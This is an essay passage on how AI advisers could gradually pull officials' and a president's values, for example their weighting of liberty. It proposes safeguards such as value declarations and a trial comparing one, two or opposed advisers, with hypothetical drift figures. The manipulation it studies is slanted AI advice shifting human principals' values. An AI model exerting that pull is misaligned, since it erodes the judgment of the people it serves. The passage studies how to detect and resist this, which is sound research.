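A legislature is harder to ignore, because it can refuse to pass a law or pay for it. An adviser would have to influence dozens of members to change the majority, and members who owe their seats to different voters have reasons to resist. But a legislature mainly stops a ruler whose views move away from its own, and the invented president moved towards the views of hers, which already wanted the surveillance bill. A legislature is also too slow to supervise a president's daily orders.

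The president could instead declare her values in advance by publishing, on her first day, how she would decide a set of sample bills. A law could require her to explain any later decision that contradicts what she published and to wait three months before it takes effect. This would bind her less than the document Parfit's young Russian signed, because she could still change her mind.

Such a declaration could give an early warning. With a weight of 70 on liberty, she would veto a bill whose gain in security was only twice its loss of liberty. She would sign it from her sixth month, about four years before she signs the surveillance bill. But real bills don't come with such numbers, and people would argue about whether a decision contradicted the declaration. A single contradiction would also prove little, since she might have learned something, so the response should be limited to requiring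 an explanation and a delay.

The three arrangements work best together. The declaration shows that something has changed, the counsellors can ask her why, and the legislature can act if her answer is poor. All three depend on the ruler being unable to abolish them. An insecure dictator would treat an independent counsellor as a likely plotter, perhaps with good reason.

### A trial of plural advice

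The long trial that could settle whether AI advisers change officials' values could also test whether competition protects them. Besides a group with no adviser and a group with one slanted adviser, it would need three more:

- a group with two advisers that share a lean
- a group with two opposed advisers, whose members must read both every time
- a group with the same opposed advisers, whose members may consult whichever they like.

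The table shows what each group might look like after two years if half its members start with a weight of 60 on liberty and half with 70, and if the advisers' combined pull is 2% a month.

| Advisers | Started at 60 | Started at 70 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| One or two leaning towards 40 | 52.3 | 58.5 | 55.4 |
| Opposed, must read both | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 |
| Opposed, free choice of the closer one | 52.3 | 77.7 | 65.0 |

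Three of the four averages are identical. Researchers who compared only averages would conclude that opposed advisers protect officials perfectly, even in the last group, where every official has moved by almost eight points. They would have to follow each official separately and compare the spread of values in each group with the spread among officials who had no adviser. A narrower spread would suggest that the panel was pulling officials towards its midpoint, while a wider spread would suggest that officials were choosing advisers who agreed with them.

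The researchers could borrow a method from Carro and colleagues, who sometimes followed a debate with a question on a related subject that the debaters hadn't discussed. If officials had heard about surveillance for two years, the researchers could ask them about detention without trial. If the officials' views had changed on both subjects, the change would be more likely to reflect their values than if their views had changed only on surveillance.

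The trial would show that competing advisers slow value drift if the values of officials who read both opposed advisers stayed closer to those of the no-adviser group than the values of officials with one adviser did, and if the difference remained after the advisers were gone. The free-choice group matters more for rulers, because nobody can make a head of state read a briefing. The trial couldn't answer the question if a single slanted adviser didn't change anyone's values in two years, because there would be no drift for a second adviser to slow.
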